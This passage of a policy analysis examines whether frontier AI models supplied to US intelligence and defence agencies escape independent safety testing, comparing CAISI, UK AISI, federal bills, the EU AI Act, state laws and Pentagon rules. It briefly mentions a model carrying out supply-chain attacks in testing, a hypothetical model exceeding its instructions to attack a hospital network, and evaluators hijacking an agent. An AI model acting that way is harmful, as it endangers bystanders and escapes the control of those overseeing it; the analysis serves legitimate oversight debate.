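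Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling", and argued that secret, voluntary rules are no way to regulate such an important technology. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, and gives the hypothetical example of a president who makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

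Other critics object to the classified benchmark itself. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) argues that powerful systems need consistent checks against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. His view carries some weight because he established CAISI, although he now runs an AI company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to accepting AI's outputs on faith in institutions rather than on verifiable evidence.

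I think the critics are right about the rules and only partly right about the benchmark. Public tests let outsiders check the government's work, but they are also easier to game. Secrecy is particularly harmful when the government is the user, because the public can't tell whether the framework forbids an agency from using a model until testers have finished or has no rule about it.

### Whether CAISI can act as an independent check

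An agency could still ask for an independent test even though the order doesn't require one, and CAISI would be the obvious body to run it. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in autumn 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that order changes very little for most companies in the immediate future.

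CAISI's three agreements of May 2026 gave it good access on paper. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that evaluators from other agencies can also take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. These experts know about risks that a standards agency may not, but some of them could come from agencies that want to use the model.

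The centre has very little money for this work. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

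Leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. According to Transformer, people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent head on 8 November.

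CAISI's work has also become less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed its description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, and its testers found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. But Transformer also notes that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or its findings may have stayed secret. An agency with the right clearances might see results that the public can't.

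The centre's independence is now in doubt as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and funding. That is a serious argument, since CAISI's evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision about Fable, and testing provides little protection if decision-makers ignore it.

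However, the new arrangement creates a conflict of interest when CAISI tests models that the government wants to use. The White House is promoting the use of AI across government, and Trump has appointed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to his new Super Intelligence Force. If CAISI's findings go first to people who are eager to deploy a model, its tests start to resemble an agency's own acceptance testing. The evidence is still thin. The claim about the reporting line rests on two anonymous sources, the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, and neither source claimed that anyone had altered a finding.

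Company-funded audits could further reduce CAISI's role. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the administration and the six signatories of its voluntary accord set dates for these steps at a meeting on 3 December. None of the commitments CNA lists requires a test before an agency adopts a model.

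### The dispute over British testing

UK AISI could make up for some of CAISI's weaknesses. It has more money and staff, and it has no stake in whether an American agency adopts a particular model. But its early access depended on the Trump administration, which had asked developers to withhold new models. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed that request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the story.

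It is unclear how much testing the request prevented. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, so the request either came later or didn't stop all such work. It is also unclear how the reversal fits with the August framework. Axios reported in August that companies didn't know whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. Conner still listed sharing models with foreign governments as an open question two days after the Telegraph's story.

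Even a short interruption could matter to an American agency with early access. While UK AISI was shut out, the agency might have had to rely on the developer's own tests and whatever testing CAISI could do. No law barred the companies from sharing their models with Britain, and the administration could legally make the same request again.

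## Bills and company proposals for mandatory testing in the United States

None of the main federal proposals for mandatory testing expressly exempts work for the government. But some apply only when a model reaches the public, and others contain definitions that a company could use to avoid a test or report when it works with an agency.

To compare the proposals, suppose a large Californian company finishes a powerful model over the winter. On 1 March it delivers a modified version, trained to refuse fewer requests, to an intelligence agency, whose analysts start using it that day. On 1 June the company releases the standard version to the public. If each proposal were law, would anyone have to test the agency's version before 1 March?

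### OpenAI's blueprint and its procurement rule

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), a blueprint for federal law, calls on Congress to fund and strengthen CAISI first. Once the centre has enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to "undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release". CAISI would assess a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the overall risk of the deployed system. It could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

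Congress would also set CAISI a deadline. If the centre missed it, for instance because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that this brings "mandatory" closer to "advisory". The requirement would weaken as CAISI got busier. Khan suggests that CAISI could instead get a limited extension when it misses a deadline.

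The blueprint doesn't exempt government collaborations. But delivering a model to one intelligence agency isn't a public release, so the CAISI requirement wouldn't apply on 1 March. The blueprint also lets companies share models with "testing partners" before CAISI has finished, and an agency could be one of those partners.

A separate recommendation on government purchasing fills much of this gap. Agencies would have to ban frontier systems from government-owned computers and devices unless the systems had undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". They also couldn't buy products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. The evaluation would have to cover the system as deployed, including its safeguards, "rather than the underlying model in isolation". In the example, the agency's version refuses less than the standard one, so it would need its own evaluation before the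 analysts could use it.

This would make the rules stricter for government use than for public release in one respect. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the standard model to the public, but agencies would still have to wait for an evaluation.

The word "recognized" is the main weakness. An evaluation by CAISI would presumably count, and one by a CAISI-certified private assessor might too. But the blueprint doesn't rule out an agency recognizing its own acceptance testing, which would be a substitute review. The blueprint also names nobody to enforce the ban if an agency ignores it.

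Khan considers the purchasing rule one of the blueprint's more enforceable ideas, because the government controls its own purchasing and needs no new powers. However, no recognised evaluation standard exists yet, and Khan warns that the rule could in practice limit agencies to a short list of established companies. OpenAI would probably be on that list, so it has a commercial interest in the rule as well as a safety argument for it.

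The blueprint also depends on CAISI growing substantially. Khan says a House discussion draft from the same week implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for the centre, about ten times the budget the Associated Press reported. Without such an increase, CAISI would often miss its deadlines, and agencies that obeyed the purchasing rule could wait a long time for new models, which would give them a strong reason to ask for waivers.

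### Anthropic's framework and "general access"

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework. In an accompanying essay, Dario Amodei argued that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the company's ideas as going far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

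The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would also have to regularly bring in an independent evaluator, who would get access to the company's most capable models and publish a review of the company's latest risk report.

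Anthropic offers lawmakers several options for blocking unsafe models. In the main one, a government agency could act if a company skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator lacked time, access or independence, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. One proposed safeguard against abuse would require the agency to seek these remedies in court. Separate fines for skipping a required evaluation would rise with the company's global revenue.

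Khan compares Anthropic's approach to aviation regulation, with the government able to block or reverse deployments that fail. But the framework doesn't require an outside evaluator to finish testing each new model before release. The government's power to block would mostly apply after something had gone wrong.

The framework has no clause on government work, so the result for the intelligence agency depends on how the framework's reporting rules define deployment. A company must publish a system card when it deploys a sufficiently new or risky model "for general access". The agency's version isn't for general access, so it wouldn't need one. The company's risk report, due at least every six months, must cover "all models the developer serves externally", which would include the agency's version. But if the company had published a risk report in January, the next wouldn't be due until July,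 when the analysts would already have been using the model for four months.

This gap matters because the framework treats weaker safeguards as a reason for a new system card. A company would have to publish a card if it gave the general public a version that refused much less than an earlier model of similar ability, but not if it gave that version only to an intelligence agency. Anthropic's Claude Gov is a product of this kind. Under the framework, Anthropic would have to cover it in its risk reports but might never have to publish a system card for it.

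The company could also redact details in the public risk report for national security reasons. The independent evaluator would still see the full report and could comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This would be a useful check, although the evaluator might see the report only after delivery.

Another provision would apply to the agency itself. It would require third parties with "privileged or pre-deployment access" to models they could misuse, including versions with reduced safeguards, to maintain suitable security. This would help prevent theft of the agency's version, but it wouldn't require anyone to test how the model behaves.

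### Senator Warner's bill and access for the NSA

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) on 21 July. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the bill would require companies to give the NSA access to covered models at least 21 days before introducing them into interstate or foreign commerce. The White House order makes similar access voluntary. Under Warner's bill, companies would have to hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it. A company that failed to do so would receive a warning and have seven days to comply, after which it could be fined at least $100,000 a day.

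"Commerce" covers more than public release. American law generally treats a sale across state lines as interstate commerce, even if the buyer is a federal agency. In the example, the company would therefore probably have to give the NSA access to the agency's version by 8 February. The outcome is less clear if company engineers and agency staff built a model together in a government laboratory and never sold it. The company could argue that such a model had never entered commerce.

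The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) says the bill would create a "mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models before deployment. But King & Spalding reads it as requiring only that companies give the NSA access to the models. Under that reading, the NSA couldn't stop a release or force a company to fix a fault, and the company could deliver the model to an intelligence agency after 21 days even if the NSA hadn't finished testing it.

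The NSA might want to use the models it tests, as it might under the White House order. If it were the customer in the example, it would receive the model for testing in February and for use in March, so its test would be a substitute review. The test would be more independent if the customer were a different agency.

The bill would also make companies list covered models on a public registry before the models enter commerce. If this applied to models built for classified work, the registry could reveal that they existed. Intelligence agencies could reasonably object and might ask Congress for an exemption from the bill. A confidential part of the registry would solve the problem, and companies would still have to give the NSA access.

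### The FRONTIER Act's exclusions

On 2 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the House draft Khan refers to. It has sections on CAISI, transparency, independent audits and state AI laws. In July the two introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of the draft. The new bill has no section on CAISI, so it wouldn't by itself provide the money the centre needs.

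The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write and follow a safety framework, but it would not require a government test before release. The framework would have to explain how the developer assesses each model for catastrophic risk and how it uses the results when deciding whether to deploy the model. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to review their safety work and report at least every six months. Its reviews would also cover models used only internally.

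Developers would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they deploy it. The report would have to include the results of any catastrophic risk assessments under their framework. The bill defines deployment as making a model available in commerce "to a third party for use". An intelligence agency is a third party, so the company would have to publish a report on the agency's version by 1 March. Each violation could cost up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation.

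The bill lets a developer delay publishing its report if national security requires a deployment to be confidential, provided the developer gives the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time of deployment. The delay ends when the developer first deploys "such model" without those restrictions. If the standard version released on 1 June counts as the same model, the company would have to publish then. Otherwise, the report on the agency's version could stay secret indefinitely, though an official outside the intelligence agency would have seen it.

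This is a sensible compromise because it protects the secret and keeps the duty to report. But the bill has two exclusions that could weaken oversight of government work.

The definition of deployment leaves out access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". The bill doesn't explain this exclusion, but one obvious reason is that outside testers need to see a model before the developer can report their results. In the example, however, the company and the agency could describe their work as joint development. Analysts could then use the model for some real intelligence work without any report, as long as development remained the main purpose. The exclusion is the closest thing in these proposals to an exemption for government collaborations, although it would apply equally to a private partner.

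The definition of catastrophic risk also expressly excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". California's SB 53 has almost identical wording. The bill gives no reason for this exclusion either. Its likely purpose is to spare companies from having to treat an authorised military or intelligence operation as a disaster they must prevent. If the agency planned to use the model in a lawful cyberattack on a hostile government, the company wouldn't have to assess the damage the attack itself might cause.

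The bill is less clear about a model that goes beyond its instructions. If a model attacked a hospital's network during an otherwise lawful operation, the company might argue that the harm came from government activity. A regulator could reply that nobody had authorised the attack, and that the bill separately lists a model evading its user's control as a source of catastrophic risk. The regulator's argument seems better, but the bill's wording leaves room for dispute. Supply-chain attacks like the ones UK AISI saw from GPT-6 Astra would raise the same question if they happened during government work.

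The exclusion would also limit the bill's strongest power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to ten years in prison.

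An order could apply to particular users, so in theory the Secretary could stop the delivery to the intelligence agency without affecting other customers. But the Secretary couldn't base the order on risks from lawful federal activity. Stopping the delivery would also mean overruling another part of the same administration, which might be politically difficult even if the law allowed it.

### How the proposals compare

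The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938), from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would make compliance with a federal testing programme a condition of deployment. Its effect on the intelligence agency would depend on what counts as deployment. The delivery on 1 March would count under a definition like the one in the FRONTIER Act, but not under one limited to public release.

| Proposal | What triggers the duty | Who tests or reviews | Power to block | Result for the agency's version |
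|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Public release, or use by an agency | CAISI; for agencies, any "recognized" evaluator | None over public release; agencies must refuse unevaluated systems | Needs an evaluation before use |
| Anthropic's framework | General access; a risk report every six months | Developer and independent evaluator | Optional, mostly after a violation | No outside test required before delivery |
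| Warner's bill (S.5061) | Entry into commerce | NSA | None | NSA probably gets access by 8 February but may not finish testing |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Making a model available to a third party for use | Developer, with regular outside reviews | Emergency orders only | Developer must report by 1 March, unless the delivery is mainly for development or evaluation |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (S.2938) | Deployment | Federal programme | Yes, if the developer doesn't comply | Depends on the definition of deployment |

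OpenAI's purchasing rule is the best of these proposals for the agency's version, if a "recognized" evaluation must be independent. It is the only one that plainly requires evaluating the modified system before government use. The FRONTIER Act has a better trigger for developers because it counts delivery to any third party. A law that combined these two features would close most of the gap, but it would still need to limit how much real work an agency could do with a model received for development or evaluation.

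### After the November elections

None of these proposals has become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and could change the definitions when they do.

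The FRONTIER Act seems to be the most active of the bills. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns models supplied to government, so the exclusion for lawful federal activity could remain in the new version.

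Warner's bill has made less progress. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026). AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. The Great American AI Act was only a discussion draft, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would also need to be reintroduced.

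OpenAI has continued to press for a law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress in September to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. He also called for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop. This call goes further than the June blueprint, but he still pointed to the blueprint as the way forward and didn't propose giving CAISI the power to block a release.

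Some AI companies have also suggested an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. King & Spalding mentions reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the companies. Such a body could set testing rules for its members, including rules for models supplied to government. But it would have no obvious power to stop an agency from using a model that a member had already delivered.

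## Exemptions for government work in laws already passed

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that make exceptions for some government work. Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to test their models. It also has the broadest exception, which covers military, defence and national security uses. The three state laws mainly require companies to disclose how they test, so their exceptions are more likely to keep information from the public than to exempt a model from testing.

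### The EU's national security exclusion

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A company must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a "high-risk" system, such as one that helps police evaluate evidence. This is a check that the system meets the Act's standards on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Companies do most of these assessments themselves, so few would count as independent tests. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards, and reduce any serious risks they find.

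Article 2(3) exempts a system from the Act if it is supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The full wording, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers any type of organisation, so both private contractors and ministries can use the exemption. It also applies whether or not the system has been modified. An intelligence service could therefore buy a civilian product, weaken its safeguards and use it without a new assessment.

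The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Recital 24, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the Act, deals with systems with mixed uses. Suppose a company makes software that recognises faces in video footage. If it sells the software to both an intelligence service and a police force, it must complete the assessment, although the intelligence service's own use stays outside the Act. If it builds the software only for the intelligence service, it needs no assessment. But if the police later use that version in a murder inquiry, the Act applies, and the police must ensure the software complies.

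These rules only work if people can tell national security from ordinary public security, which the Act does cover. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that this is difficult in law and in practice. In a counter-terrorism operation, for example, an intelligence service and a police force could use the same software on the same suspects.

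### Why the drafters excluded it, and who objected

The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) records that the European Commission's original proposal excluded only systems for military purposes. National governments then pressed to exclude national security as well.

The drafters based the exemption mainly on the EU's treaty, which leaves national security to the member states. For military uses, they also considered public international law a more appropriate framework, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. The treaty is a good reason for the EU not to tell an intelligence service how to run its operations, but a weaker reason to let a private company skip tests on a product because its customer is an intelligence service.

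The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group, proposed amending Article 2 so that the Act would adequately protect fundamental rights. Vogiatzoglou argues that the final exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law. In a 2020 case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a British law that required phone and internet companies to hand over data in bulk to intelligence agencies. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply because the matter concerned national security. The Court disagreed because the law imposed duties on private companies.

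An AI developer is also a private company, so the same reasoning could keep its duties within EU law even when it supplies an intelligence service. However, the Court was interpreting a privacy directive, and the AI Act's exclusion expressly covers every type of organisation. Vogiatzoglou thinks a future ruling could bring the exclusion back into line with the case law, but until then companies can rely on the current text.

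### Whether the exclusion covers the model underneath

Article 2(3) excludes AI "systems" and doesn't mention models. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a tool for analysing satellite images, and many systems can run on one general-purpose model. It is therefore unclear whether a developer still has to test a powerful model that it supplies only to a defence ministry. No court appears to have decided this.

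The Act's wording favours testing, because it has separate duties for model developers and its drafters named models when they wanted an exemption to cover them. The European Commission's summary of the Act describes an exemption for research on "an AI system or model" before release, but mentions only systems when it describes the military exemption. A practical argument for testing is that a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous regardless of who its first customer is.

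But Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security in general terms. A ministry that commissioned a secret model could argue that EU testing and documentation duties would interfere with those powers. It would also be odd to exempt a finished military system but regulate its main component, particularly if nobody else would use that component.

The case for testing seems stronger when the developer also sells the model commercially. But a commercial release in the EU would trigger the testing duties anyway, so the dispute matters most for models that only governments can use, such as Claude Gov. The national security argument for an exemption is much more persuasive for a model built at one ministry's request.

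### Emergency use before an assessment

Article 46 lets a national regulator allow someone to supply or use a particular high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* lists the permitted grounds, including "exceptional reasons of public security" and the protection of people's lives, health and key infrastructure. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must be finished "without undue delay", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 46*.

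In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. That protects people whose data the police have used, but it can't undo a cyberattack or an injury.

Article 46 only postpones the assessment, whereas Article 2(3) removes it. Article 46 also requires the regulator to decide on a particular system, so someone other than the user considers the risk. That makes it a much better template for government work that is too urgent to wait for a test. It doesn't let anyone postpone the separate tests for general-purpose models.

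### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, but the laws do not require any particular test. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish summaries of the assessments and their results.

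This can make testing compulsory indirectly. If a company's framework includes a promise to test every new model for hacking ability, skipping the test breaks the law. But the company writes the framework and could make a weaker promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues partly for this reason that "mere transparency is insufficient". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents California's approach more favourably, as a way to build evidence for future regulation.

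New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that its obligations were broad and lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois enacted its own law in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes that law's requirement for annual independent audits as a significant step beyond the New York and California laws.

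| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Requires a particular model test | No | No | No |
| Requires an outside check | No | No | Annual audit of compliance |
| Excludes risks from lawful federal activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives way to conflicting federal contracts | Yes | No | No |
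| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework, rather than test the model. Auditors get access to unredacted documents, but companies can restrict how auditors handle national security material, for example by banning notes or requiring them to read it on the premises. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a promised test on a government model, but audits happen once a year, so the agency might have used the model for months by then. Companies can also redact national security details from the copies they give state officials.

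### The exclusion for lawful federal activity

Like California's SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws exclude risks from lawful federal activity. California legislators added the exclusion by amendment, along with other changes that narrowed the bill, according to a State Assembly analysis. The exclusion probably had the same aim as the matching one in the FRONTIER Act.

The exclusion should have little effect on tests of a model's general capabilities. A company that tests whether its model can break into computer networks will get the same result whoever the customer is. The company could more easily leave out risks specific to a federal mission, such as a planned cyberattack that spreads beyond its target.

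Some duties also apply despite the exclusion. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the laws list this separately from harm caused by a catastrophic risk. If a model escaped an agency's control and someone was hurt, it seems the developer would still have to report it.

But the exclusion also weakens protection for whistleblowers in California and Illinois. Both states protect certain safety staff who report that their company's activities pose a serious danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who thought a lawful Pentagon project was dangerous might not have that protection. The engineer could still report that the company had broken the state's AI law, and other whistleblower laws might apply.

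### Other ways to avoid disclosure

Suppose again that a Californian company gives an intelligence agency a modified model, trained to refuse fewer requests, on 1 March. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report on a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" by the time it deploys the model. The company must describe in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. If it looked only at changes in capability, it might decide that a lower refusal rate didn't count. If it did publish a report, it could redact details to protect national security.

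All three laws also exclude models shared mainly for development or evaluation, as the FRONTIER Act does. Illinois's law adds "researching", which could cover much of the work at a national laboratory.

The laws may not cover models that governments build for themselves at all. New York and Illinois apply their duties to a "person", and both define that word in terms of private individuals and nongovernmental organisations. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, also exempts by name the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed project that provides computing power to researchers at New York universities. The exemption makes little difference unless Empire AI trains a model large enough for the law to cover.

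Only SB 53 has a clause that waives its requirements where they conflict with a federal contract. If a contract required a company to keep a model's existence secret, for example, the company would not have to publish a report on it. A contract that barred the company from sharing information with state officials could also override its duty to report incidents. The clause covers the whole Act, including its whistleblower protections.

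Such a clause has a fair purpose, because a company shouldn't have to choose between breaking a state law and breaking a federal contract. But the agency and the company write the contract, and the clause doesn't require anyone else to agree that the secrecy is necessary.

### How far the US Constitution requires these exemptions

States can't fully apply their AI laws to federal agencies, because the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars them from directly regulating the federal government's operations. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Maryland couldn't require a federal mail driver to have a state driving licence. By the same reasoning, California couldn't order the Pentagon to test a model before using it.

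Private suppliers get less protection, and states can usually apply general rules to them as long as the rules don't discriminate against the federal government or the people it deals with. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld labelling and reporting rules for companies that sold alcohol to military bases. But in *United States v. Washington* (2022), it struck down a state law that made compensation claims easier for federal contract workers at a nuclear site than for other workers. So a state can probably require all large AI developers to report on their models, including models they sell to federal agencies, but it probably couldn't impose extra duties only on companies that supply the federal government.

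A compulsory test would be harder to defend than a reporting duty. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas couldn't require a state licence from a contractor building at an Air Force base, because the state would in effect be reviewing the federal government's choice of contractor. If a company had to pass a test required by California before it could deliver a model to the Pentagon, the Pentagon could make the same objection.

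Some exemption for federal operations is therefore unavoidable in state law, but these clauses seem to go further than the Constitution requires. A rule that makes a private company assess the risks of its own product doesn't directly control what an agency does with it. A separate provision already makes SB 53 give way wherever federal law overrides it, so the contract clause must either repeat that protection or extend it. In New York and Illinois, a contract alone wouldn't excuse a company, which would have to persuade a court that the Constitution or federal law did.

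The doctrine doesn't restrict Congress, which could require tests for models that federal agencies use. Some of the federal bills would also override parts of the state laws.

### Whether anyone has used the exemptions

No company or agency appears to have publicly relied on any of these exemptions, in some cases because the rules don't apply yet. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the EU's high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Nobody needs an Article 46 waiver from those rules until they apply.

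Companies could already be using the EU's national security exclusion or California's contract clause without the public knowing. The EU exclusion applies automatically, so a supplier doesn't have to ask permission or notify a regulator. SB 53 doesn't require a company to announce that it relied on the contract clause, and the contract may be classified. A company that redacts a published report must normally describe the redaction and give its reasons, but the public learns nothing from this rule if the company publishes no report.

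Official reports are unlikely to reveal much either. California's first annual summary of serious AI incidents, due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised, combined information, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise national security. The state could learn more by requiring companies to tell a cleared official, in confidence, each time they rely on the contract clause. The official could then publish the number of cases without naming the agencies or the models.

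## How the Pentagon tests and buys frontier models

Lawmakers have mostly left the military to check its own AI. This is safe only if the Pentagon's checks are about as good as the outside tests they replace. The Pentagon has many checks, and for some risks they are probably better than anything CAISI or UK AISI could run. But it also wants to use the models, and since January 2026 its leaders have pressed staff to field new ones quickly.

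### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's best-known rule on AI, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The current version dates from January 2023. In general, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it.

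The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) considers a significant loophole. Engineers can still test the weapon under a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to approve it.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used either the review or the waiver. Human Rights Watch cites a report that a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

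The senior review also doesn't cover most uses of frontier models. A model isn't a weapon if it summarises intelligence reports, or if it suggests targets to an officer who decides whether to strike. According to a Washington Post story relayed in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost a thousand targets on the first day of their war with Iran. If officers approved each strike, the senior review would not have applied, even if they had little time to check the model's suggestions. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions, because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

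In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. RTVI reports that no new version had appeared by the end of September. In a letter about the update, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops from friendly fire. He also warned that foreign adversaries could cause such incidents by manipulating systems the military had fielded too hastily. CAISI's hijacking of ChatGPT Agent shows that such manipulation is possible, at least with a civilian product.

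The new directive could be looser than the old one. A draft UN text required a person to check targets chosen by AI until American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement in early September, according to RTVI. But the US position in UN negotiations is only weak evidence of what the Pentagon will require of itself.

### The June memorandum

Trump's instruction to update the directive is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The memorandum deals mainly with national security systems, the government information systems used for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. M-25-21, a separate set of AI rules from the White House budget office, covers other government systems.

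The memorandum immediately rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its accompanying guidance. The replacement policy for national security systems wasn't due until early September, so agencies may have had no common policy for three months, though they could keep following their own rules. The new policy is meant to match the civilian rules only "to the extent appropriate", so its drafters can decide how far to depart from them.

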